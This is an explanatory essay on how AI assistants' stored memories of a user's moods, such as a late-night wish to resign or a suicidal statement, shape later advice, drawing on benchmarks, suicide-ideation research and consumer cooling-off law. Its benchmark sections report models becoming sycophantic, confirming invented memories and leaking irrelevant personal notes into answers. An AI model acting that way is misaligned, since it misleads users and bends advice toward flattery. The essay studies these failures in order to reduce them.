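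Therapists use such records with clients who have agreed to keep them, and trials of that therapy don't show that an assistant's notes would work as well. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest chatbot summaries that users can inspect, correct, delete and share with a therapist or trusted friend. In their survey, people whose AI had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions to seek professional or crisis support had no detectable link with doing so.

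## What stored statements do to later answers

A stored note about a difficult night affects the user only when a later prompt includes it. The model then generates its answer from the notes and the new question together, and no earlier step filters out irrelevant notes. If the user asks how long to soak dried beans, the note "User is unhappy at work" makes a remark about comfort food after a hard shift slightly more likely. The store affects the answer whenever *P*(*y* | *M*, *q*), the probability of an answer *y* given the memory store *M* and the question *q*, differs from *P*(*y* | *q*), its probability without the store. The two should sometimes differ, as when someone with a nut allergy asks for a recipe, but a user's feelings about work have no bearing on how long beans need to soak.

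### Why models use irrelevant notes

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, looked for a cause in the models' attention, the weights that set how strongly each piece of the input feeds into the next word. After adjusting for length, they found that the models gave stored notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to what changes an answer. Retrieval adds to the problem, because the memory systems returned notes even when a question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed.

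Their benchmark has 1,700 test questions for 20 users. Answers lose points if they bring in personal details needlessly, defer to the user, or give nearly the same reply to different questions. On questions wholly unrelated to the user's notes, such as one about web protocols from a user whose notes concern cooking, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the memory system. Across models and question types, memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%. A plain search of old conversations lowered scores the least, and systems that built summaries or profiles generally lowered them more.

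Some questions seem to be about the user but aren't. If the user asks what their sister should put in a resignation letter, the stored statement "User wants to resign" closely resembles the question but contains no information about the sister. On deceptive questions of this general kind, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 99.6 to between 37 and 59.

Memory also made the model more likely to agree that users had said things they never said. Its score for rejecting invented memories fell from 68 to between 22 and 27. Part of this drop may be trivial, since a model without notes can simply answer that it has no record. Still, if a user asks, "Didn't I tell you I'd made up my mind to leave?", a model with memory might wrongly say yes.

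### Leakage and deference

Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish memory-induced sycophancy from cross-domain leakage, in which a note from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another, where it is irrelevant. They tested 18 models on 200 cases of each, with 4 to 16 notes in the prompt, and added 100 cases in which the model needed a note to answer well. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. Here are the rates for six of the models:

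| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 91% | 100% | 12% |

GPT-4o leaked little, but it also missed or only partly used the notes in more than half the cases that needed them. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and almost always used helpful notes, so a model can keep leakage low and still make good use of its memory.

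Two features of the test push the failure rates up. The researchers used software to search for notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a leakage or sycophancy case as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. If a share *f* of cases fails under this rule, the share of single answers that fail lies between 1 − (1 − *f*)^(1/3) and *f*. For sycophancy in GPT-5.2, that range is 26% to 59%. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

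The notes did cause much of the leakage and sycophancy, though. Shuffling notes between cases cut leakage to between a half and a twelfth of its previous rate, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy. Cases about professional beliefs, the largest group in the sycophancy test, had an average failure rate of 93%.

### What goes missing when a chat becomes a note

Turning a conversation into notes can itself do damage. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Recalling Too Well* with a benchmark called MIST. One language model played a user with a mistaken view about science, medicine or a moral question, and another played an assistant who kindly corrected it. The model under test read either the conversation or notes that one of three commercial memory services (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it, then answered a multiple-choice question on the same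 subject.

Bensal and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly with no context, and measured how often it switched to the answer that the user's mistake implied. These are the results for the moral questions:

| Model | Raw conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 41% | 35% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 40% | 22% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6% | 55% | 48% | 21% |
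| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 70% | 61% | 32% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9% | 47% | 31% | 17% |

The rates were far lower on the science and medical questions. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% with the raw conversation to between 2.8% and 4.3% with notes. Notes did worse than the raw conversation in 29 of 30 comparisons across both sets of questions.

The services often left out the assistant's side of the conversation. In one case, the simulated user argued for going to a work seminar with a cold, and the assistant warned about spreading the illness. Mem0's note began, "User believes attending work commitments while unwell demonstrates dedication", and omitted the warning. The model switched to the wrong answer when given that note, but not when given a summary that covered both sides.

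A stored note can also leave out the user's doubt. Suppose the user writes, "I'm probably just tired, but I'm done with this job," and the assistant reminds them of the spring plan. If the note is only "User wants to resign", it omits the doubt, the reminder and the hour of the message. A model that reads the note three weeks later can't recover them, however well it reasons.

Shortening alone doesn't explain the effect. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with summaries of various lengths, the summaries produced on average 57% as much sycophancy on the moral questions as the notes had, and sycophancy didn't rise steadily as the summaries got shorter. The wording that introduces the notes also contributes. With a minimal introduction, the sycophancy rate was 13% for the full conversation and 28% for the notes. With the introduction normally used for memories, the rates were 21%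 and 31%.

Adding a date to a stored statement also doesn't seem to be enough to prevent sycophancy. MemOS writes notes such as "On March 25, 2026, the user expressed the belief", which resemble the dated event that seemed the best way to record the 1:40 a.m. message. On the moral questions, its sycophancy rates were lower than Mem0's but still more than three times those of the raw conversation. The services differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding dates.

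When the simulated user accepted a firm correction before the conversation ended, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42% to 7%. Saying "Ignore that, I'm just tired" during the conversation at 1:50 a.m. may therefore work better than saying it the next morning, after the assistant has written its note. Mullick and Tüzün's software rarely suppressed a statement after the user withdrew it.

### Advice for real users

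MIST's users were simulated, and most defended one view for a whole conversation. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used the conversations of 38 American students who asked a chatbot everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

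| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with raw history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

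A memory profile made three models much more agreeable and had no clear effect on the other two. Llama 4 Scout reversed the pattern in MIST, since the raw history affected it but the profile didn't. Jain and colleagues suggest that Llama may be bad at writing profiles. It also produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories, which the researchers had to exclude.

Some of the extra agreement did not come from information about the user. Machine-written conversations without personal details raised agreement by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise, which may have had its own effect, as the introductory wording did in MIST. The rates without any context suggest that the models already tended to agree, perhaps because of training on user approval.

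This study comes closest to testing a request for career advice, because real people supplied the histories and the questions were about everyday conflicts. But the researchers built their own simple memory system, so the figures don't measure how ChatGPT or Claude behaves with its own notes.

Models also took on a user's political outlook, but only when they had inferred it accurately from the conversations. They could become more agreeable in general without an accurate understanding of the user, so an assistant could become too agreeable about the user's job without having learned anything accurate about what they want from it.

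### Letters and feelings

Notes can also affect what an assistant writes to other people. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models stored preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and asked them to write formal messages to recipients such as a loan officer. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the preferences that suited the message and 86% of those that didn't. GPT-5.2 was more selective, at 87% and 41%. One model explained a user's rental history to a tenant-screening company in the style of a comedian. All ten could list the stored preferences perfectly, so the problem was in judging when to leave one out. A request for blunt, sarcastic replies made on a bad evening could similarly affect a job application the assistant writes later.

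Profiles may also change how a model interprets feelings. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must identify what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, whoever the user is. Yet adding a user profile significantly changed most models' accuracy, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 91% to 80% with a profile of a privileged user, and to 77% with a profile of a disadvantaged one.

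The effect varied a lot between models. Some lost less than a point, and GPT-OSS 20B improved. The researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions because the answers might reasonably depend on the person, so each of the remaining 33 is worth about three percentage points. The profiles described wealth, family and connections, not moods. If notes about mood have a similar effect, "User is burnt out" could lead an assistant to find exhaustion in a message about an ordinary dull day.

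### What caution costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful with its notes. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When a stored view conflicted with evidence, the instruction improved performance by 32% with the full conversation history and by 10% with a memory system called A-Mem. But when the user wanted a personal answer, it lowered performance by 13% to 21% in every setup. Averaged over all tasks, the instruction improved performance only with the full history and slightly lowered it with all three memory systems.

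Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, reducing average performance by 10% to 28%, apparently because it made the model stick more firmly to an answer that its notes had already influenced.

Yoon and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they told models to include preferences that suited the task and leave out the rest. The instruction cut the share of unsuitable preferences that Gemini 3 Pro applied from 86% to 13%, and the four models in this comparison lost only about one to four points of appropriate use. However, their cases were easier to judge, since three annotators had to agree on every label. Few people would dispute that emojis don't belong in a letter to the tax office, but they might well disagree about how much a three-week-old wish to resign should affect career advice.

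Filtering notes before they reach the model can also remove helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a strict threshold for how closely a note had to resemble the question. Average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the notes instead, leakage fell to 31% and failures to use a helpful note rose only to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed. This is probably because a note that invites deference is usually about the subject of the question, so a relevance filter doesn't remove it.

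Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy more by changing the notes than by adding a warning about them. On the moral questions, a warning about Mem0's notes reduced sycophancy from 41% to 27%. Making Mem0 extract notes from the assistant's turns as well reduced it to 20%, and replacing the notes with summaries of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 13%. Both changes to the notes also slightly improved factual recall on a separate test.

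Neither is ready for everyday use. The summaries had no way to reconcile new statements with old ones, so they would probably get worse over months. Notes that also drew on the assistant's turns often mixed up the two speakers. After the resignation message, such a note might say that the user has mixed feelings about leaving, when only the assistant had expressed doubts.

### Three weeks later

Suppose the user sent the message on 3 June. On 24 June, they ask, "Work will pay for a supervisor course if I stay another year. Should I do it?" The memory store contains the note "User wants to resign".

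The note is about the same job, so a relevance filter would correctly let it through. If the user still wants to leave, committing to another year could be a bad mistake, but an answer that relies on the note could discourage them from taking a useful course if they felt better by the morning of 3 June.

The user hasn't said which answer they would like, so the stored wish may be the only opinion the model can defer to. The model might begin its answer with "Since you're planning to leave", which the user can correct. It might instead list the drawbacks of the commitment first and at greater length, which the user would find harder to notice because every sentence could be true.

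If the store also contains the spring plan, the model has two conflicting notes. Xiang and colleagues tested conflicts in which a newer preference had replaced an older one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on the outdated preference in 16% of cases when it read the full history, and in 41% when it used Mem0's notes. The newer preference was correct in those cases, but here the newer statement may no longer apply, so a rule that favours the latest note could make the advice worse.

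Most of these tests used stored beliefs, personal traits or style preferences, so applying their results to moods takes some inference. A belief gives a model a position to agree with, unlike a mood such as "User was exhausted." A desire such as "User wants to resign" is somewhere in between, and Dash and colleagues found desires far more often than emotions in real memories. *MemEmo* (2026), a benchmark on emotion in memory systems, reports that these systems struggle to follow changes in users' feelings, but this doesn't show how an outdated feeling affects advice.

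None of these studies tested this directly. Researchers could ask a model the course question several hundred times with no note, with the note "User wants to resign", and with a dated note that includes the user's doubts and the assistant's reply. Comparing how often the model advised against the course would show how much the stored wish and its wording affected the advice.

Without such evidence, the assistant should probably ask: "On 3 June you said you were done with this job. Is that still how you feel? It matters here because you'd have to stay another year." If the user says no, the assistant can weigh the course against the spring plan. If they say yes, it can look for a qualification that doesn't tie them to the employer. The question reminds the user of a bad night, but the extra year justifies asking. The assistant would have no reason to bring it up if the user had only asked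 about soaking beans.

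## Statements of crisis that should not simply fade

Suppose the message at 1:40 a.m. had been "I don't want to be alive any more", and the next day the user asked how long to soak dried beans. With or without memory, the assistant's first reply should take the message seriously, ask whether the user is safe, and point them to a crisis line or someone they trust. Memory matters from the next morning, when the user may sound perfectly well. The statement is evidence of a risk that can last much longer than the state behind it. But because that state often lasts only hours, a rule that lets passing moods fade would treat the statement like the wish to resign.

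### How quickly suicidal thoughts change

Most researchers used to ask people about suicidal thoughts months or years apart, so they couldn't see how the thoughts changed within a day. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) asked by smartphone four times a day, four to eight hours apart. They spent 28 days following 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year, and also followed 36 psychiatric inpatients for the length of their stay.

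In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings of suicidal thoughts differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation of that person's own ratings. Nearly everyone had at least one change that large. Hopelessness and loneliness rose and fell with suicidal thoughts, but they didn't help predict the next rating once the researchers accounted for the current one.

The first group's ratings also showed no steady rise or fall from morning to night. The test checked only for a straight-line trend, so it could have missed a peak in the small hours. Still, the result gives an assistant no reason to discount a suicidal message because of when it was sent.

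Even surveys a few hours apart miss many changes in suicidal thinking. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues studied 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, participants answered five surveys a day, and during some hours they answered one every ten minutes. The estimated average duration of a severe desire to die was 9.5 hours based on the widely spaced surveys, 1.4 hours based on the ten-minute surveys, and about three hours based on a model that used all the data.

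That model assumes an episode is equally likely to end at any moment. If episodes last three hours on average, the chance that one under way at 1:40 a.m. continues without a break until 9:40 is e^(−8/3), or about 7%.

A person's current intent to act predicted their later intent for only two or three hours, while their desire to die predicted later desire for about 20 hours. Desire tended to rise before intent did. Zero was the most common rating of desire for 56% of participants and of intent for 74%. Coppersmith said in Harvard University's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023) that even recently suicidal people are "not thinking of suicide most of the time".

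A cheerful question about beans at ten in the morning is weak evidence that the danger has passed, because people who are in danger at night often have cheerful mornings.

### What one statement predicts

Although the thoughts fluctuate, a single statement is still evidence about the person. In the state-trait model, an assistant should move its estimate a fraction *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*) of the way towards a new statement. If it knows nothing else about someone, *P* is the variance between people and *R* is the variance within one person. Kleiman and colleagues found that differences between people made up 53% of the variance in the first group and 67% in the second, so *K* would be 0.53 or 0.67.

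The first group averaged 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 12. If one member gave a single rating of 10, the best estimate of their usual level over the month would be between 6 and 7. This calculation is rough because many ratings were zero, and it applies to people who had recently attempted suicide, which most users of an assistant have not done. But it illustrates how a statement made in a passing state can still be very informative about the weeks around it.

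Suicidal thoughts can also return for years. *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a third of people who have suicidal thoughts still have them two years later.

Predicting a death is much harder. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, combined 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people. The odds of later suicide were 3.4 times as high for people who had expressed suicidal thoughts as for people who hadn't. Yet the risk for any one person was low:

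| | Psychiatric patients, current or former | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide, of those who had expressed suicidal thoughts | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Had expressed suicidal thoughts, of those who died by suicide | 46% | 22% |

The people in the second column are more like an assistant's users. If 1,000 users expressed suicidal thoughts, about three would later die by suicide. A user's not mentioning such thoughts offers little reassurance, because 78% of the people in that column who died by suicide had expressed none when assessed.

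The individual studies disagreed widely, and some found no link. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites a meta-analysis in which suicidal thoughts didn't reliably predict suicide among patients with mood disorders. Most researchers assessed people once and followed them for years, so their results don't show how long a single statement should count. McHugh and colleagues warn clinicians against false confidence when a patient reports no suicidal thoughts, and against "determinism" when a patient reports them.

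Changes in a patient's ratings over time may be more informative than any single rating. In *A pilot study using frequent inpatient assessments of suicidal thinking*, Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues tried to predict which psychiatric inpatients would attempt suicide after leaving hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model based on patients' average ratings scored 0.81, and one based on how the ratings changed scored 0.89, according to HCPLive. Rapid fluctuations were the strongest predictors.

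*Real-time Monitoring Detects Patterns of Suicidal Thoughts*, from Massachusetts General Hospital, gives a reason not to let statements of crisis fade, since the patients with severe and persistent suicidal thoughts were the most likely to have made a recent attempt. The hospital advises clinicians to assess both the average severity of these thoughts and how much it varies. An assistant could assess neither from a note that reads "User has been suicidal". It would need to know when the user had these thoughts and when the user felt better.

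### OpenAI's safety summaries

An ordinary memory store is a poor place for notes about a user's crisis, because the assistant may use them in answers that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI has built a separate kind of note. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) explains that a user may show signs of distress in one conversation and then, in another, make a request that looks harmless by itself. The request may look different in light of the first conversation.

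OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write "safety summaries", short, factual notes about the earlier conversation. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, for example to calm a situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. OpenAI doesn't intend them for personalisation or long-term memory, so a summary of a crisis shouldn't affect advice about a training course.

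OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time", but doesn't specify how long in its announcement. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on how long ChatGPT should consider earlier context, but OpenAI left out their answer too. Users therefore can't tell from the announcement whether a bad night will count for two days or a year. OpenAI also mentions no way to read or correct a summary.

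In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the changes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These gains are large, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative improvement, a starting rate of 50% would have risen to about 70%, and a starting rate of 70% to about 97%. OpenAI also designed and ran the tests itself. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so the extra caution doesn't seem to make ordinary use worse.

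Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI doesn't publish the spread of scores, so the factuality average could conceal serious mistakes. It could mean that every summary scored 4 or 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. Even a small error can matter a great deal in this kind of note, for example if it attributes to the user thoughts they feared a friend was having.

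### Advice in the weeks after

Even with an accurate note, an assistant can give advice at the wrong time. Min and colleagues measured this with a framework called CARE, which they developed with three mental health professionals. They simulated 22 users, each in 72 versions that varied in tone and knowledge of health. They ran each version through every combination of three types of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm and anxiety) and three storylines: no crisis, a crisis that the user never mentioned again, and a crisis that the user later brought up. This gave 14,256 simulations.

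Advice counted as premature if it urged longer-term steps while the user still needed immediate support. After crises, 7.4% of the advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same conversations. The rate was lower in calm stretches for all 22 users, so a general tendency to give premature advice does not alone explain the rate after crises.

The assistant had memory in every storyline but still gave some advice too early. Overall, 21% of its advice was premature when the user never mentioned the crisis again, compared with 15% when they did. The scoring may explain part of that difference, because a user counted as having moved on only after two separate messages showed it. Someone who went back to chatting about holidays may therefore have remained "settling" for a long time.

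The opposite mistake was most common after anxiety crises. When users never mentioned the crisis again, 42% of the advice they received once they were ready for next steps was still meant to calm them, compared with 26% after suicidal thoughts and 19% after self-harm. Anxiety was also the only type of crisis after which such advice was reliably more common than in calm stretches. For example, a user who asks for help with a job application might get another breathing exercise.

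The assistant rarely said anything harmful. Clinicians' criteria for unproductive behaviour applied to about 2% of sessions. The larger problem was missing support, such as follow-up questions:

| Type of crisis | Sessions missing expected support, crisis never mentioned again | Sessions missing expected support, user brought it up |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 83% | 67% |
| Self-harm | 61% | 38% |
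| Suicidal thoughts | 59% | 31% |

Users who brought up the crisis themselves got more complete help, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes memory will make up for what users don't say.

The 14,256 simulations all derive from 22 people, and a small language model, Qwen 3-8B, simulated every user. Language models also did most of the scoring, with human checks on samples. Gemma 4-31B was the only assistant in the main experiment, and other assistants may time their advice quite differently. When the researchers tested their memory system on one simulated user, Gemma made 13 recommendations over 30 sessions, while ChatGPT 5.4-mini, with its own memory set-up, made 56.

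The assistant had memory in every storyline, so the results can't show whether forgetting the crisis would have helped or harmed. Min and colleagues also leave open whether an assistant's unprompted check-ins might reduce the risk of relapse or remind people of a struggle they would rather not discuss.

### Missed warnings and the worst night

An assistant may hold the only record that someone was in danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Nobody can know whether a chatbot with a better memory would have changed what happened. But if a user has told only an assistant, and it lets the statement fade, nobody will know to watch for the thoughts returning.

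Systems meant to pass on such warnings can fail. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and the parent accounts received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Safety summaries may work better, since these tests looked only at alerts to parents.

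More sensitive detection would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag many people who were never in danger. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a very good detector catches 95% of these users and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag about 140 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about seven in eight flags would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that useful detection requires tolerating some false positives.

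People can't easily check every flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Experts don't always agree on how to respond, either. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on 71% to 77% of them.

Even a correct flag can do harm if the assistant treats it as a lasting description of the person. Someone who wrote one desperate message in June might find the assistant still treating them as fragile in December, when they want a frank opinion about a business plan. Users who expect a disclosure to affect how the assistant treats them months later may also keep quiet about a crisis, leaving the assistant unaware of it.

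### Different lifespans for different purposes

How long a statement should count depends on what the assistant does with it, because the harm from a mistake varies with the use. Both worries leave this out, since they rest on the assumption that a statement must either stay or go.

Let *r* be the chance that the user is still vulnerable. Let *M* be the cost of ignoring the statement when they are, and *F* the cost of acting on it when they aren't. Acting on it is worthwhile as long as *rM* is greater than (1 − *r*)*F*, which means

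*r* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 40% on the morning after the message and halves every 30 days. The same statement then counts for very different periods:

| What the assistant would do | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Smallest *r* that justifies it | How long the statement counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an ambiguous, possibly dangerous request more cautiously | 99 times as high | 1% | About 160 days |
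| Ask how the user has been | 4 times as high | 20% | 30 days |
| Give more cautious career advice | Equal | 50% | Not at all |

The message is the same in every row, and *r* falls at the same rate, so only the consequences differ. A little extra caution about a rare kind of request barely affects the user, so even a small remaining risk justifies it. But career advice that assumes the user is fragile could lose them a good job.

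OpenAI already has a simpler way to separate what its assistant remembers from what the company keeps for safety. A temporary chat creates no memories, but OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says the company may retain a copy for safety purposes for up to 30 days. The assistant would therefore not remember a suicidal statement made in such a chat, but OpenAI could still have a record of it during that period.

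If a designer makes *M* large enough, as anyone thinking about a death will want to, the formula's threshold approaches zero and the assistant keeps the statement forever. The harm counted for a false alarm must therefore include the effects of storage itself, such as leaks and users who stop confiding. Those effects are hard to estimate, which is a good argument for also setting a fixed limit on how long the assistant keeps the statement.

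Elapsed time is also a crude measure of recovery. Wang and colleagues describe the weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital as the period of highest risk for suicide attempts, so a statement made shortly before admission shouldn't lose half its weight during the stay. The CARE framework doesn't use a half-life. It moves a user towards recovery when their own messages show it, and returns them to the beginning if there is a new crisis. A safety note could follow the same rule up to its time limit, though a single "I'm fine" shouldn't close it, because people sometimes say this while still in distress.

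Separate lifespans work only if the assistant can keep the purposes apart. A separate process would have to read the crisis note, decide whether the new request raises a safety concern, and pass the note on only if it does. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses safety summaries only when relevant, but doesn't explain how ChatGPT decides.

The note should also record what happened next. "3 June, 1:40 a.m.: said they didn't want to be alive. 4 June: said they felt safe and had rung their sister" is still a warning, but it avoids defining the user by one night. If the user deletes the conversation that morning, the assistant can remove any personal note at once and keep the safety note until a date the user can look up.

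## Delay, confirmation and instructions given in advance

The user who wrote early on Wednesday about resigning probably knows by Friday afternoon whether they meant it. If the assistant can leave the decision open until then and ask, it has less need to guess from the age of the note or the hour it was written. Consumer law has relied on a similar idea for decades, with modest results.

### The right to change one's mind

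American law gives buyers three days to cancel certain contracts, including many they sign at home with a salesperson present. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed 155 businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors, that gave their customers written notice of this right. 35% said buyers never cancelled, and another 29% said fewer than one in a hundred did. Sovern also cites a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, in which not one buyer had used the right.

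Most of those buyers may have been content, since only 28 said they were less than very satisfied. But about four in five received their goods after the three days had passed, too late to cancel if they disliked them. Sovern suggested in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may also offer better deals because buyers can back out, but he conceded that the periods might be doing no good.

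Buyers elsewhere seem to use such rights more. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) estimates that about 8% of consumers in the Australian state had used one in the previous two years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because this estimate counts people rather than contracts and Victoria allows ten days for doorstep and telephone sales. The agency concludes that cooling-off periods help most when people decide quickly, under pressure or in a temporary emotional state, and are likely to change their minds before the period ends. The resignation message fits the first condition well, but whether it fits the second depends on how long the mood lasts.

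A right to cancel lets the contract stand unless the buyer acts, whereas under a waiting period, like the one Victoria imposes before issuing a firearms licence, nothing takes effect until the period ends. The difference matters because people tend to leave things as they are. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, reports that customers stayed with their first choice even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

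If an assistant sent the resignation letter on Friday unless the user objected, some users would resign because they did nothing. If it kept the letter until the user said "send it", some would stay for the same reason. The second mistake is easier to repair, because a user who stayed can still send the letter on Monday, while one who resigned may not be able to withdraw it.

Delay can also harm the user, though. Someone who must give notice by the end of the month could miss the deadline because of a two-day pause and have to wait another four weeks. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) shows, in a model of buyers with projection bias, that neither a compulsory cooling-off period nor a right of return always leaves consumers better off.

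### A pause of a few seconds

Much shorter delays can change behaviour when people choose them for themselves. The phone app one sec interrupts users when they try to open an app they picked in advance, such as Instagram. It shows a message, makes them wait briefly, and then lets them continue or give up.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open a target app, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Carrying through 64% of the remaining 63% of attempts leaves about 40% of the original openings. That is a reduction of about 60%, close to the overall 57% that the researchers report.

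A separate online experiment tested the parts of the pause on 500 people who were offered social media videos. The option to give up reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message asking people to reflect didn't. An assistant that only adds "Are you sure you want to resign?" may therefore be using the one part that didn't work. Putting "Keep as a draft" next to "Send" would probably work better.

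The six-week results compare people with their own first week using the app. They had installed it because they wanted to cut down, so some might have used their phones less without it. One of the researchers, Frederik Riedel, also releases the app, as TIME reports, so he has an interest in its success. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, a randomised trial of a similar app, found that it reduced problematic smartphone use and time spent on the worst apps, but not problematic social media use.

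Opening Instagram is also a habit that people repeat many times a day, often without thinking, and someone who gives up can try again a minute later, whereas few people resign out of habit. But an assistant, like the app, could impose a pause without knowing the user's mood. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes this as a limitation of current phone tools, which respond to behaviour and not to the user's internal state. For an assistant it may be an advantage, because a pause before sending any resignation letter treats sober and drunk users alike and requires no record of which they were.

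### Asking again

The assistant has to choose when to raise the matter. Most irritation passes overnight, but sadness often lasts for days, so Friday is a reasonable but not a safe first guess for a message sent early on Wednesday. If the user asks on Thursday about a work-funded course, the assistant should raise the matter then, because the answer affects the advice.

Asking on a calm afternoon can also bias the answer, since users may forget how bad the nights are or not feel free to say so. A "no" on Friday is good evidence that the user doesn't want to send the letter, but the assistant should still keep the dates of the four bad nights.

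The assistant should also occasionally ask about the spring plan. If users have to confirm only what they say at night, their older plans gain an advantage simply because nobody questions them.

The wording of the question affects how much the answer is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of users still hold the wish by Friday, and that 90% of those say yes when asked. If a neutral question also gets a yes from 10% of the users who have dropped the wish, then a yes means

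0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

that the wish has lasted. "You're still planning to leave, right?" might get a yes from 40% of those who have dropped it, because agreeing is easier than explaining. The figure then falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. "You were exhausted on Wednesday. Do you feel better about work now?" would push people the other way.

Even a fair reminder can alter a decision. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the sellers who gave only written notice of the right to cancel said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned it aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers who mention the right may differ in other ways, but an assistant that keeps saying "you can still change your mind" is probably influencing the decision as well as informing the user. People can also adopt an AI agent's preference as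 their own, as in Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's experiment. This is another reason to offer the options without recommending one.

Research on phone tools gives some idea of how much interruption people will accept. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a review in which strict lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users, and another study in which people abandoned self-tracking tools that didn't adapt to their changing circumstances. Neither shows how many questions a week people would accept from an assistant. The safest course is to save questions for wishes where a mistake would do harm, and not to ask people to confirm a minor request, such as one for sad songs, days later.

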